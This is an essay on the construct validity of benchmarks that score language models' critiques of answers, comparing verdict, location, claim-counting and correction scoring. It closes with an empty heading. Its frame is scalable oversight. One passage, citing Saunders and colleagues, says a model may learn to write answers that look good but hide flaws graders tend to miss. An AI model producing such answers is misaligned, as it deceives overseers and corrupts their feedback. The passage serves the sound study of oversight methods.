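# Construct validity problems in critique ability benchmarks

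## What a critique benchmark is meant to measure

A critique benchmark tests how well a language model can criticise an answer to a question. The model being tested, called the critic, receives a question and an answer written by someone else, usually another model. It writes an assessment of the answer, called a critique, which the benchmark's designers turn into a score. Many designers score only whether the critic called the answer correct or incorrect. AI safety researchers care about these scores because a model that criticises well might help people supervise other AI systems, including on work they couldn't check alone. Whether a high score is evidence of that ability is a question of construct validity, the degree to which test scores support claims about the ability the test is meant to measure.

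### Why an overseer would want a critique

Companies train chat assistants partly through reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people grade the model's answers and training pushes the model towards answers that earn high grades. The method can be no better than the graders. McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, expect models to reach a point where even experts cannot reliably judge their output. The contractors in their study, who reported a median of five years' Python experience, already needed around fifty minutes to review one piece of code.

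One proposed remedy is to give the overseer, the person who must judge the AI's work, a critique that lists the answer's alleged flaws. The overseer then only has to decide whether each flaw is real. *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (Saunders, Yeh and colleagues, 2022) argues for this approach on the grounds that checking a bug someone has pointed out takes less work than finding it. The paper also warns that if graders lack such help and do not look carefully, a model may learn to write answers that seem good but contain the flaws graders tend to miss.

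The experiment used summaries of short texts. Paid labelers listed every flaw they could find in a summary, either alone or with up to eight model-written critiques. With the critiques, they found about 50% more flaws. Some summaries contained an error that the writer had planted and tried to hide. Labelers caught it 27% of the time alone and 45% of the time with critiques (give or take 5 points in each case). The extra criticisms were mostly valid too, since the writers of those summaries judged 71% of the assisted labelers' criticisms valid, against 73% for the unassisted. Still, a patient reader could have done this task without help, so the result does not show that critiques let people oversee work they could not evaluate themselves.

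Later papers are more cautious. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* warns that critics also invent bugs, which could lead people into mistakes they would otherwise have avoided. *Confirmation bias* (2025) calls meaningful assistance "non-trivial" to provide when the judges know that the AI is usually but not always right. *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) starts from the problem that people find it harder to add anything where the AI already judges better than they do, and tests ten forms of AI assistance for people checking facts.

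### The parts of a critique

A critique can contain up to four things. The verdict is the critic's judgement of whether the answer is correct or, when the critic compares two answers, which is better. The location is the step or passage where the error occurs. The explanation describes what is wrong there and why, and the correction is a repaired step or answer.

A probability problem in an appendix to *RealCritic* (Tang, Li and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark built on reasoning problems, shows how much these can differ. The problem is to find the probability of getting fewer than two heads in three flips of a fair coin. Qwen2.5-72B-Math-Instruct, a mathematics model from Alibaba, correctly states that there are 2³ = 8 equally likely outcomes, but then restates "fewer than two heads" as zero heads, one head or exactly two heads. It therefore counts 1 + 3 + 3 = 7 outcomes and answers 7/8. Only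 the 1 + 3 = 4 outcomes with zero heads or one head qualify, so the right answer is 4/8 = 1/2.

Now suppose that three critics look at this solution and all return the verdict "incorrect". The wording below is invented for illustration.

| Critique | Text | Location | Explanation | Correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate | "Incorrect. You included the outcomes with exactly two heads. Only four outcomes have fewer than two, so the answer is 1/2." | Right | Right | Right |
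| Misdirected | "Incorrect. There are not eight outcomes. You can get zero, one, two or three heads, which makes four." | Wrong | Wrong | Wrong |
| Bare | "Incorrect. I get 1/2." | None | None | Final answer only |

An overseer with the accurate critique can settle the matter in seconds. The misdirected critique sends the overseer to the only sound part of the solution. An overseer who follows its advice and changes nothing else will count three cases out of four and get 3/4, which is also wrong. (One who also dropped the two-heads case would get the right answer, 2/4, but only by luck, because the four cases are not equally likely.) The bare critique leaves the overseer with two rival answers and no reason to prefer either. This hardly matters on a coin problem, where anyone can redo the sum, but it matters a great deal when the problem is too hard for the overseer.

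A scorer who checks only the verdict gives all three critiques full marks. Tang and colleagues also found this problem in real critiques when they had graduate students read them.

Saunders and colleagues had already treated spotting a flaw and stating it as separate abilities. They had a model choose the better of two answers, first using its own estimate of whether each answer contained a flaw, then using human ratings of how valid and severe its critiques were. On summaries, the model's own estimates picked better answers than its critiques did, by about the same margin at every model size. On addition problems and a reading-comprehension task, the critiques picked better answers. They interpret the summary result to mean that models detect flaws they do not state. They also suggest that the model may recognise a labeler by writing style and predict from that how flawed the answer is likely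 to be. Such a verdict could often be right, but it would give an overseer nothing to check.

### Validity, and what it means for critique

Psychologists have long had the same problem with tests of intelligence and anxiety, and the vocabulary comes from them. *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (Cronbach and Meehl, 1955) defines a construct as a postulated attribute of people that is assumed to show up in test performance. Its example is a test whose scores correlate at .50 with how much students' palms sweat when they are told they have failed an exam. Testers can use the correlation to predict sweating without interpreting it. But if someone claims that the test measures proneness to anxiety, a critic can fairly reply that it may measure academic ambition, and deciding between the two requires further evidence.

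The same point applies to models as to students. Saying that a model's verdicts matched the label on 80% of items only reports a result, while saying that the model is good at criticising answers makes a claim about a construct. An obvious rival explanation is that the model may be good at solving the problems. Cronbach and Meehl mention a similar case in an analysis of "empathy" tests, in which a judge briefly observed somebody and then predicted that person's answers to a questionnaire. The scores depended on how the judge perceived people in general, so a high score was no evidence that the judge had picked up anything from the particular person observed. In the same way, a critic can score well on verdicts without picking up anything from the particular solution.

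They think evidence of this kind should be used to state how valid a test is, not to certify that it "is valid". Several sorts of evidence bear on the degree of validity.

Cronbach and Meehl treat content validity as a question of whether the test items are a sample of the universe that the investigator cares about. For critique, that universe is the range of answers an overseer would really have to judge, with the errors those answers contain. The coin problem represents only a small part of it, because the solution is short, there is one definite answer and one error, and any adult can check it. A thousand such items would provide little evidence about the ability to review a large program. Tang and colleagues chose reasoning tasks because a single definitive answer makes automatic scoring possible, which is a sensible reason but limits the range of answers sampled. Content validity also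 requires sampling the abilities that critique involves, and a test that records only verdicts doesn't sample the ability to locate, explain or correct errors.

Discriminant validity requires that a test's scores be distinct from scores for other abilities. Campbell and Fiske (1959), in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, observe that a test can fail by correlating too highly with tests it was meant to differ from. Their classic case is a test of "social intelligence" whose validity R. L. Thorndike examined in 1936. Three of its subtests correlated at only .23 to .31 with one another, but at .29 to .40 with differently designed subtests of general mental alertness. Campbell and Fiske conclude that the data fail to establish social intelligence as a separate ability.

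The corresponding worry for critique is re-solving, where the critic works out its own answer and compares it with the given one instead of checking the given steps. Re-solving would produce a critique like the bare one of the coin problem. Cronbach and Meehl show how one might quantify this kind of problem. If one defines creativity as independent of knowledge, and a creativity test correlates at .40 with a test of arithmetic knowledge, then at least .40² = 16% of the reliable variation in its scores is unrelated to creativity. The same calculation does not work for critique, because critique depends partly on problem-solving. Someone who cannot do probability will struggle to criticise the coin solution, so some correlation between the two abilities is expected and harmless. A benchmark still needs evidence that problem-solving ability does not explain all the reliable variation in its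 scores.

Criterion validity is the degree to which a score predicts the outcome people care about, which here is better judgement by human overseers. Testing it for critique would require several models, a benchmark score for each, and an independent measure of how much better overseers judge with each model's critiques than without them. The scores would then be correlated with those improvements. A test can have criterion validity even if the task it sets is of no interest in itself. Cronbach and Meehl remark that an employer may not care whether a worker can manipulate blocks, and may still use a block test that predicts good work. Similarly, a crude verdict-only benchmark would be serviceable if its scores reliably tracked help to overseers. But the measure of help can itself be poor. If overseers rate critiques by how helpful they feel, and cannot tell a real flaw from an invented one,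 their ratings are no more trustworthy than the benchmark. The summary experiment used planted errors to get around this problem, since the person who wrote each error knew what it was.

### From an item score to a claim about oversight

Cronbach and Meehl insist that anyone who claims construct validity must show "explicit, public steps of inference". For a benchmark that scores verdicts, the steps are roughly as follows.

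1. The label is right, so that an answer marked incorrect really is incorrect.
2. A critic whose verdict matches the label has found the real fault (or, for a correct answer, has checked that there is none).
3. Success on these items carries over to other answers and other kinds of error.
4. The skill that carries over is skill in criticising, and not just skill in solving.
5. An overseer who reads such critiques judges better than the same overseer would alone.

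The first four steps lead from a score to "good at critique", and the fifth leads to "useful in oversight". Strength at one step does not make up for weakness at another. In the coin problem, the label is beyond dispute, but the inference still fails at the second step for both the misdirected critique and the bare one. The fifth step can fail even for a flawless critic if the overseer does not believe it or has learned from worse critics to approve everything.

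### How often benchmark designers offer evidence

*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) found that this happens about half the time, though it reviewed language model benchmarks in general rather than critique benchmarks specifically. The review started with 46,114 papers published between 2018 and 2024 at six leading conferences in machine learning and language processing. A keyword search cut these to 2,189, and screening by GPT-4o mini cut them to 522. A team of 29 experts then went through those by hand and kept 445. They coded each paper for what its benchmark claimed to measure, the tasks and scoring it used, and the evidence it gave for the claim.

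Of these papers, 53.4% presented some evidence that their benchmark was valid, and 78.2% defined what it was meant to measure. The reviewers classed 47.8% of those definitions as contested, meaning that the term has many possible definitions or no clear one. The 53.4% and 47.8% figures are rough, because two reviewers coding the same paper agreed only 54% of the time on the validity question and 49% of the time on the contested-definition question. Corrected for chance, agreement was about 0.3 on both questions, where 1 is perfect agreement.

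Another of their figures matters more for oversight. They report that 31.2% of papers compared their results with a more realistic setting, but the appendix tallies show that most of these papers qualified because the reviewers judged the benchmark itself realistic. Only 23 papers compared benchmark results with results from a more realistic setting, and that comparison is the closest thing in the review to a test of criterion validity.

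Bean and colleagues turn their findings into a checklist with eight headings:

- define the phenomenon;
- measure only that phenomenon;
- make the items representative;
- acknowledge the limits of reused datasets;
- prepare for contamination (test items turning up in a model's training data);
- compare models with proper statistics;
- analyse the errors that models make;
- justify the claim to validity.

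They apply it to GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems and one of the sources for *RealCritic*. They find GSM8K a generally valid measure of school mathematics, though contamination has probably raised scores over time. They ask for more care when people extend the result from "math problems" to "logical reasoning".

With critique benchmarks, it is similarly easy to conclude that a model criticises well when it has only been shown to match labels. Under their first heading, Bean and colleagues recommend that designers identify the sub-components of what they measure and measure each separately. For critique, that means separate marks for verdict, location, explanation and correction. The accurate critique of the coin solution earns all four, the bare critique earns the verdict mark and perhaps the correction mark, and the misdirected critique earns only the verdict mark.

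## How benchmarks turn a critique into a score

Most designers score one part of a critique or have another model grade the whole text, and few score all four parts separately. The usual rules are to check the verdict against a label, check the location given for the error, rate the text against a reference critique, count its individual claims, or check the correction. Researchers developed most of these rules in 2023 and 2024 on models that are now far out of date, but later teams have kept using them.

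### Matching the verdict

*Critique Ability of Large Language Models* (Luo, Lin and colleagues, 2023) defines critique ability as "the capacity to identify flaws in model responses to queries". Its benchmark is called CriticBench, a name that another team gave to a different benchmark the following year. It has 3,234 items, built from questions in three existing tests: GSM8K, HumanEval (Python programming problems) and TruthfulQA (questions that people often get wrong because of common misconceptions). Google's PaLM-2 models wrote the answers, exactly half of which are correct.

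A mathematics answer is labelled correct if its number equals the stored one, a program if it passes its unit tests, and a TruthfulQA answer if it picks the stored option. The team generated 780,000 answers and kept the ones most likely to separate strong critics from weak ones. For mathematics and question answering, they chose wrong answers from those that gave the model's most common wrong result. For code, they chose programs that passed most of their tests but failed at least one.

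The critic writes an analysis of the answer and ends it with "correct" or "incorrect". Its score is

verdict accuracy = verdicts that match the label / all items

averaged over eight runs. Luo and colleagues state openly that they are "disregarding the correctness of the intermediate analysis". Their defence is that earlier studies found a strong correlation between sound intermediate reasoning and right final answers, so the verdict can stand in for the analysis. This seems weak. Those studies looked at models solving problems, where a final answer can take thousands of values and is hard to hit by luck. A verdict can take only two.

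In their opening example, PaLM-2's critique earns the point by identifying a buy-one-get-one-free offer that the solution left out. A critique that objected to a correct step instead would also have earned the point, as in the coin problem.

Guessing scores 50% because half the items are correct. A missing verdict counts as "correct", so a model that never produced a readable verdict would also score 50%. The largest PaLM-2 model scored 54.14% on the programming items, which is hard to distinguish from guessing or from never producing a readable verdict.

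### F1 and what to compare it with

The second *CriticBench* (Lin, Gou and colleagues, 2024) divides critical reasoning into critique ("identifying issues in provided responses") and correction ("proposing suitable modifications"). Its 3,825 items come from 15 datasets covering mathematics, common sense, symbolic puzzles, programming, and algorithmic tasks such as counting objects. Eight models from the LLaMA, Vicuna and GPT families generated the answers.

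Labelling started with automatic matching, as in the earlier benchmark, but GPT-4 then checked each answer and people settled any disagreements between the two. One question asks how long two machines need to make ten yo-yos if one machine takes 6 minutes per yo-yo and the other takes 9. The solution calculates 120 minutes and ends with "The answer is C) 120". Option C is 36 minutes, the right answer, so the automatic check passed the solution because the letter matched. The reviewers changed the label to wrong. They did the same with a program that was supposed to pick out words of prime length but recognised only the primes 2, 3, 5 and 7, which was enough to pass every test. A flawed solution that passed both checks would probably have kept its "correct" label, since people reviewed the cases where the checks disagreed.

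Instead of accuracy, Lin and colleagues use F1, a score that combines two rates:

precision = answers rightly called wrong / all answers called wrong

recall = answers rightly called wrong / all answers that are wrong

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The benchmark uses F1 partly because the numbers of right and wrong answers may be unequal. Its baseline is the F1 of random guessing, which is 50.80 on a scale of 0 to 100. Since 51.63% of the answers are wrong, labeling answers as right or wrong by coin flip identifies wrong ones with a precision of 51.63% and a recall of 50%, which gives that F1.

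But a critic with no ability can beat random guessing by calling every answer wrong. Its precision is then 51.63% and its recall is 100%, which gives an F1 of 68.1. When the prompt included worked examples, only GPT-4 beat that, with 86.04. Mixtral-8×7b scored 63.98, and two models trained specifically to write critiques, Auto-J and UltraCM, scored 65.29 and 61.11. Lin and colleagues conclude that models above 13 billion parameters have some critique ability because they beat random guessing. The higher baseline weakens this conclusion, though it may still be true. A critic that caught half of all errors and never raised a false alarm would have an F1 of only 66.7, so a critic with real but cautious judgement can score below 68.1.

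F1 depends heavily on how often the critic objects. Vicuna-13b labeled 22.04% of answers as wrong when the prompt asked only for a verdict, and 4.8% when the prompt also asked for an analysis. Its F1 fell from 40.99 to 11.84. These figures imply a precision of about 69% with the first prompt and 70% with the second, so F1 fell because the model objected less often, while its objections remained about as accurate.

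F1 also depends on the share of wrong answers, which makes it hard to compare across kinds of task. About 66% of the mathematics answers are wrong, against 34% of the algorithmic ones. A critic that catches 70% of errors and wrongly objects to 20% of correct answers on both kinds of task would score 78 on mathematics and 67 on the algorithmic items. GPT-4's drop from 92.55 to 63.51 is too large for this to explain all of it, but smaller differences between tasks could come from the share of wrong answers rather than critique ability.

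*Stepwise Think-Critique* (2025) uses a different formula under almost the same name:

balanced F1 = 2 × a × b / (a + b)

where a is the critic's accuracy on correct items and b its accuracy on incorrect ones. A critic that always objects has a = 0 and scores 0, and so does one that never objects. A coin-flipper scores 50 however many of the answers are wrong.

*When LLMs Read Tables Carelessly* (2026) still uses ordinary F1 to test critics on 3,600 segments of model answers, half of which refer to table data incorrectly. A critic trained for the task scored 78.16 and an untrained one 69.51. Flagging every segment without reading it would score 66.7, less than three points below the untrained critic.

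Lin and colleagues defend scoring verdicts alone. They argue that detailed criteria suit only particular tasks, that human annotation is expensive, and that GPT-4 makes errors when it grades and could hardly be tested against its own grades. They add that the most important thing in reasoning tasks is to judge whether the reasoning and its result contain errors. The practical points are fair, but the last argument is harder to accept because a critic can produce a verdict without making that judgement.

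### Matching the location

Some designers ask the critic to say where the error is and compare its reply with an annotated step:

location accuracy = flaws whose step the critic names / all flaws

ProcessBench, a set of mathematics solutions, tests whether a model can find the wrong step. Guessing is much less likely to succeed than it is with verdicts. If a solution has five steps and one is wrong, a random choice of step is right one time in five.

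Location scores are easy to misread when they cover only the errors that the critic noticed. *RPCBench* (2026) tests whether a model asked for recommendations points out a faulty premise unprompted. Three language models mark each response 0 or 1 for noticing the problem, 0 to 2 for locating it and 0 to 2 for handling it. People checked these marks on 500 responses. The detection rate covers every response, but the averages for location and handling cover only responses in which the model noticed something. A model that noticed 10 faulty premises out of 100 and located all ten perfectly would have a detection rate of 10% and a location score of 100%. The overall score includes the detection rate, so the 90 misses still lower it.

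### Rating the text against a reference critique

None of these rules gives credit for explaining an error. *CriticEval* (Lan, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) tries to grade the explanation. It defines critique ability as the capability to "identify and rectify flaws in responses" and tests four versions of it: criticising one answer, comparing two, correcting an answer, and judging someone else's critique. The answers come from nine tasks, including translation, summaries, general chat, mathematics and code. The test and development sets hold 3,608 items for written critiques alone.

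GPT-4 drafted a reference critique for each answer, and human experts revised it. GPT-4 then rates each new critique from 1 to 10 against the reference, whose rating is fixed at 8. The score is the average rating.

The score's validity then depends on how accurately GPT-4 rates critiques. Lan and colleagues had experts rate critiques and measured the rank correlation between those ratings and GPT-4's, on a scale where 100 is perfect agreement. GPT-4 reached 66.18 with the references and 47.26 without them, while the human raters averaged 79.03. So GPT-4's agreement with the experts depends heavily on the references, and a judge model without them measures critique quality poorly, or at least did in 2024.

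The procedure may also favour critiques that resemble GPT-4's own. GPT-4-turbo averaged 7.84 for written critiques of single answers, while the next best model in the main comparison, InternLM2-20B, averaged 6.03. For the same task, *CriticEval* also measures how well the critic's numerical quality scores correlate with human ones. GPT-4-turbo's lead on that measure was much smaller, at 63.54 against 58.61. The two scales aren't comparable, and GPT-4-turbo may simply have explained flaws better than its rivals. But the same family of models drafted the references and awarded the ratings, and the benchmark provides no way to rule out that this helped.

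Tang and colleagues say that *CriticEval* judges feedback much the same way as benchmarks that score the verdict. Their description fits the numerical scores better than the written critiques, because GPT-4 reads the critiques.

When critics compare two answers, Lan and colleagues show them the pair in both orders and give credit only if the critic picks the better answer both times. This lowers the chance baseline from 50% to 25%. Averaged over all the models, scores on the four mathematics and coding tasks ranged from 7.72% to 14.98%, well below that baseline. A model that tends to pick whichever answer comes first would produce this pattern, because swapping the order often changes its choice.

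Later papers reused both the data and the design of earlier benchmarks. *Training Language Model to Critique for Better Refinement* (2025) tests critics on *CriticEval* combined with the benchmark of Lin and colleagues. *MM-CRITIC* (2025), a benchmark for models that handle images as well as text, reports verdict accuracy and a rating against a reference whose score is fixed at 8. Later work seems to have used mainly the design of Luo and colleagues' CriticBench, since Lan and colleagues listed its data as unreleased in 2024.

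### Counting claims

A rating of 6 out of 10 doesn't tell anyone which parts of a critique were wrong. Sun, Li and colleagues (2024), in *The Critique of Critique*, propose a method called MetaCritique that splits the text into its smallest self-contained claims and checks them one at a time. They describe a critique as feedback that points out errors and gives actionable suggestions, and they want it to be both factual and comprehensive. That leads to a second use of precision and recall:

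precision = true claims in the critique / all claims in the critique

recall = reference claims that the critique covers / all reference claims

The final score is again the F1 of these two rates. GPT-4 writes the reference answer and critique, extracts the claims and judges each one. To test the method, the team collected 100 questions with flawed answers and 300 critiques, 100 by people and 200 by models.

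The coin problem shows how the counting works. Suppose the reference critique makes five claims: 7/8 is wrong, the solution counted the outcomes with exactly two heads, "fewer than two" means zero or one, four outcomes qualify, and the answer is 1/2. The table shows scores for the three earlier critiques and a fourth, in which a critic writes out its own solution: "Incorrect. Fewer than two heads means zero or one. Four outcomes qualify, so the answer is 1/2."

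| Critique | True claims / claims made | Reference claims covered | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 4 / 4 | 5 of 5 | 100% | 100% | 100 |
| Own solution written out | 4 / 4 | 4 of 5 | 100% | 80% | 89 |
| Bare | 2 / 2 | 2 of 5 | 100% | 40% | 57 |
| Misdirected | 2 / 4 | 1 of 5 | 50% | 20% | 29 |

Claim counting distinguishes the three original critiques, which verdict matching could not do. More worryingly, the written-out solution scores 89 without mentioning the mistake in the solution being critiqued, because the one claim that identifies the mistake counts for no more than each of the other four.

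Sun and colleagues report that GPT-4's scores correlate with human scores at 0.84 for critiques written by people and 0.89 for those written by models. Simply asking GPT-4 for a rating from 1 to 7 gave correlations of 0.51 and 0.39. However, the "human" scores use the same formula, extracted claims and GPT-4 references, with people deciding only whether each claim is true or covered. A high correlation therefore shows that GPT-4 can replace people in making those judgments, but not that the formula captures what makes a critique good. There is better evidence for the formula from a test in which GPT-4 revised answers using two rival critiques. Both human judges and GPT-4 tended to prefer the revision based on the higher-scoring critique.

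Recall also penalises brevity. The human critiques averaged 3.31 claims, compared with 7.02 in the references. Human critics had the highest precision of the five entrants on the leaderboard (83.19%) but came fourth on F1 with 64.02, behind GPT-3.5, UltraCM and Auto-J, which came first with 71.14. An overseer short of time might well prefer the shorter critiques. Because every answer in the dataset has a flaw, the test doesn't measure how critics handle sound answers. Sun and colleagues acknowledge a different limit, that recall makes little sense for creative tasks, where good critiques can differ widely.

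Claim counting is alive in 2026, with a change that matters. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) scores critiques against ones written by people, and counts a claim towards precision only if it matches something in the human critique. *EnGRICH* (2026) has GPT-5.5 turn human feedback into a checklist of three to seven points and pairs each point with at most one claim. The score for a critique is

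F1 = 2M / (a + h)

where M is the total strength of the matches, a the number of claims in the critique and h the number of points on the checklist. Basing the reference on human feedback removes one source of circularity. But a true objection that the human didn't think of now lowers the score, whereas under MetaCritique it would have raised precision. For oversight this is a serious cost, as the most valuable critique is one that tells people something they had missed.

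*A dataset of rated conceptual arguments* (2026) handles the problem of unequal claims by rating correctness and strength separately. Correctness is the proportion of the critique that is right. A false remark need not lower the strength rating, although that rating is zero if nothing in the critique is right. Under the rating instructions, a critique should also generally score zero if it only complains that a position "does not justify its claims", without saying which claims or why.

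### Scoring the correction

Where a problem has a checkable answer, designers can avoid grading the text by asking for a repaired answer:

correction accuracy = right answers after revision / all items

Lin and colleagues and Lan and colleagues both score corrections, and Tang and colleagues build their whole benchmark around them. The obvious baseline is the accuracy of the original answers, which was 48.37% in Lin's benchmark. Several models lowered that accuracy with their corrections. LLaMa-2-70b ended at 46.93% when it had worked examples in the prompt. GPT-4 reached 69.96%.

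A second baseline is to ignore the given answer and solve the problem from scratch. Both GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 would have earned higher correction scores this way. GPT-4 got 74.33% of the questions right from scratch, and GPT-3.5 got 62.72%, compared with 51.24% after correction.

Having a different model revise the answer helps somewhat. In *Training Language Model to Critique for Better Refinement*, the critic writes a critique and the model that produced the original answer revises that answer, so the critique has to contain something useful, though that may still be just the answer. Lan and colleagues found that InternLM2-20B corrected 10.33% of mathematics and coding answers with its own critiques and 50.50% with human-revised reference critiques. They take this as evidence that better critiques lead to better corrections, which is plausible. But GPT-4 drafted those references with access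 to the correct answers, so some of the improvement may come from critiques that revealed the answer.

### Five imaginary critics

To see which abilities each rule rewards, suppose a benchmark has 100 solutions. Forty are sound, 10 reach the right answer through flawed reasoning, and 50 have wrong answers. An answer key labels 50 correct and 50 incorrect. An expert who judges the reasoning labels 40 correct and 60 incorrect. Each of those 60 has one flaw.

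The critics are as follows.

- The re-solver solves 90% of the problems, in each group alike, and never reads the steps. It calls a solution incorrect whenever the final answer differs from its own. When it makes a mistake, it never lands on the same wrong answer as the solution.
- The careful reader finds and explains 70% of the flaws in each group and raises no false alarms.
- The misdescriber names the right step as often as the careful reader does, but always gets the error wrong.
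- The coin-flipper guesses.
- The constant objector calls everything incorrect and says nothing more.

The first table shows how many solutions each critic objects to and the resulting verdict accuracy. Each sum adds the number of matching verdicts on sound solutions, right answers with flawed reasoning, and wrong answers, in that order. The coin-flipper's figures are averages.

| Critic | Objects to sound / flawed but right / wrong | Against the answer key | Against labels for sound reasoning |
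|---|---|---|---|
| Re-solver | 4 / 1 / 50 | 36 + 9 + 50 = 95 | 36 + 1 + 50 = 87 |
| Careful reader | 0 / 7 / 35 | 40 + 3 + 35 = 78 | 40 + 7 + 35 = 82 |
| Misdescriber | 0 / 7 / 35 | 40 + 3 + 35 = 78 | 40 + 7 + 35 = 82 |
| Coin-flipper | 20 / 5 / 25 | 20 + 5 + 25 = 50 | 20 + 5 + 25 = 50 |
| Constant objector | 40 / 10 / 50 | 0 + 0 + 50 = 50 | 0 + 10 + 50 = 60 |

The second table uses the labels for sound reasoning throughout. Its last column is based on the assumption that the careful reader can repair any flaw it explains, the re-solver substitutes its own answer, and the other three repair nothing.

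| Critic | F1 | Balanced F1 | Flaws located (of 60) | Flaws explained (of 60) | Wrong answers repaired (of 50) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Re-solver | 2 × 51 / (55 + 60) = 89 | 87 | 0 | 0 | 45 |
| Careful reader | 2 × 42 / (42 + 60) = 82 | 82 | 42 | 42 | 35 |
| Misdescriber | 2 × 42 / (42 + 60) = 82 | 82 | 42 | 0 | 0 |
| Coin-flipper | 2 × 30 / (50 + 60) = 55 | 50 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Constant objector | 2 × 60 / (100 + 60) = 75 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

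Verdict accuracy separates the two uninformed critics from the three informed ones, but it ranks the re-solver 17 points above the careful reader. The careful reader loses points for correctly identifying seven flaws in reasoning that reached the right answer, because verdicts are scored against the answer key.

Better labels cut the gap to five points, but the re-solver still leads. With these abilities, and with half the answers wrong, the two critics would tie at 79 if 20 of the 50 right answers rested on flawed reasoning. Few benchmark designers would knowingly accept that many. The result also assumes that the re-solver never repeats a solution's mistake. If it repeated the mistake every time it failed, it would score 90 against the key and 82 against the better labels, the same as the careful reader. This could plausibly happen on the benchmark of Luo and colleagues, who deliberately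 chose common wrong answers.

Under ordinary F1, the constant objector scores 20 points higher than the coin-flipper and only seven lower than the careful reader. Its balanced F1 is zero. The careful reader and the misdescriber get the same score under both versions because their verdicts are identical.

Location matching separates the re-solver, which scores 0, from the careful reader, which scores 42. Only grading the explanation separates the careful reader from the misdescriber. Correction accuracy again favours the re-solver, which corrects ten more wrong answers than the careful reader but can't explain what is wrong with any of them.

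Ratings and claim counts can't go in the table because they depend on what each critic writes and on who judges it. A competent judge with a good reference should give the misdescriber a lower score. The coin problem suggests that the re-solver's score would depend on whether it showed its working.

A count of located or explained flaws can also be inflated. A critic that called every step of every solution faulty would be credited with locating all 60 flaws, even though it also objected to every sound step. The careful reader's 42 is impressive because it comes with no false alarms, so the number of false objections should be reported alongside the number of flaws found.

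## Correct verdicts reached for wrong reasons

The misdescriber in the last section was a hypothetical critic that reached good verdicts but got every error wrong. Tang and colleagues looked for the same fault in a real critic. They took 100 competition problems from the MATH dataset, along with the solutions that Lin and colleagues had gathered for their CriticBench. Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, an Alibaba model from 2024, wrote critiques of the solutions, each with a verdict. Graduate students in science, engineering and mathematics then compared each critique with the problem, the reference solution and the solution under review, and rated it high or low quality.

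### How often the critique was bad

| Quality of the critique | Verdict matched the label | Verdict did not match | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 55.3% (68) | 14.6% (18) | 69.9% (86) |
| Low | 26.0% (32) | 4.1% (5) | 30.1% (37) |
| Total | 81.3% (100) | 18.7% (23) | 100% (123) |

Tang and colleagues give only percentages, so the counts in brackets assume a total of 123 critiques, the smallest number that fits those percentages.

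A verdict benchmark would report the 81.3% in the bottom row. But 26.0 / 81.3 = 32% of the critiques with a matching verdict were of low quality. The share of solutions that the critic judged correctly and also criticised well is a product:

share criticised well = verdict accuracy × share of matching verdicts that come with a good critique

Here that is 81.3% × 68% = 55.3%. Verdict benchmarks measure only the first factor.

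Of the low-quality critiques, 86% (26.0 / 30.1) got credit. The paper's introduction gives a much lower figure: "about 30% of low-quality critiques are erroneously classified as high quality". This doesn't fit the table. The 30% is close to both the share of all critiques that were low quality (30.1%) and the share of matching verdicts that came with a low-quality critique (32%), so the sentence probably misdescribes one of those figures. If so, the error understates the paper's case.

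Guessing could account for much of the 32%. Suppose that half the solutions are wrong, and that the critic either knows the right verdict or flips a coin. Its guesses will then be right about as often as they are wrong, so a critic with 18.7% wrong verdicts would also have guessed right about 18.7% of the time, which is 23% of its right verdicts. Under this model, that share falls as accuracy rises, to only about 5% at 95% accuracy. Bad critiques from a very accurate critic would need another explanation, such as re-solving the problem, which can give the critic the right verdict without showing it where the solution went wrong.

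### A flaw in the definition of quality

For each critique, the students saw only one charge and marked it true or false. The charge depended on whether the solution was right and on what the critic had said about it.

| Solution | Critic's verdict | The critique is of low quality if it ... |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong | "Wrong" | fails to identify the true error |
| Correct | "Correct" | claims that one of the steps contains an error |
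| Wrong | "Correct" | contradicts its own verdict by pointing out an error |
| Correct | "Wrong" | contradicts its own verdict by confirming every step |

The last two rules are very lenient. A critique that approves a wrong solution and confirms every faulty step counts as high quality because it doesn't contradict itself. As a result, 78% of the critiques with a wrong verdict were rated high quality, compared with 68% of those with a right verdict. Taken at face value, the table shows a slight negative correlation (about −0.09) between matching the label and writing a good critique.

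Calling every critique with a wrong verdict low quality would be at least as reasonable, since a wrong verdict misleads the reader on the main point. Under that definition, the correlation becomes +0.53, and the share of low-quality critiques that got credit drops from 86% to 58%. Both correlations follow largely from the definitions, so the study can't show how closely verdicts correlate with quality. The 32% stays the same because it involves only critiques with matching verdicts.

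Self-contradiction is a poor test because models can argue consistently for a wrong verdict. *PRIMEAPE* (Mikhailov, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026) tested twelve models as judges of 2,205 pairs of responses in seven languages. For every pair, a human annotator had chosen the better response (or a tie) on relevance, naturalness, truthfulness, safety and overall quality, and had written a reason for each choice. The study had a separate language model infer which response a judge favoured from the judge's written reason alone, then compared the result with the judge's verdict and the human preference. Judges often gave reasons that fitted their own verdicts even when those verdicts went against the human ones. Asking judges for reasons also did not consistently bring their verdicts closer to the human ones.

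The rules for matching verdicts are also much easier to meet on correct solutions than on wrong ones. A critic can pass a correct solution by approving everything, without showing that it checked anything, but on a wrong solution it has to find the true error. The 32% averages over both kinds of solution. If 60 of the 100 matching verdicts were on wrong solutions and all the bad critiques were among them, the critic would have missed the true error in 32 of 60 cases, or 53%. A critic would also have lost credit for spotting a real slip in a solution with the right final answer.

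The estimate is also rough, since 32 bad critiques out of 100 matching verdicts gives a 95% confidence interval of about 24% to 42%. The paper doesn't report the number of students or how often they agreed, and showing a rater one specific charge may have made it easier to agree with it. All the critiques came from a single model, now two years old, on one kind of problem. The study is good evidence that a verdict score can hide many bad critiques, but its estimate can't be used to correct other critics' scores.

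### Comparing a model's reasons with people's

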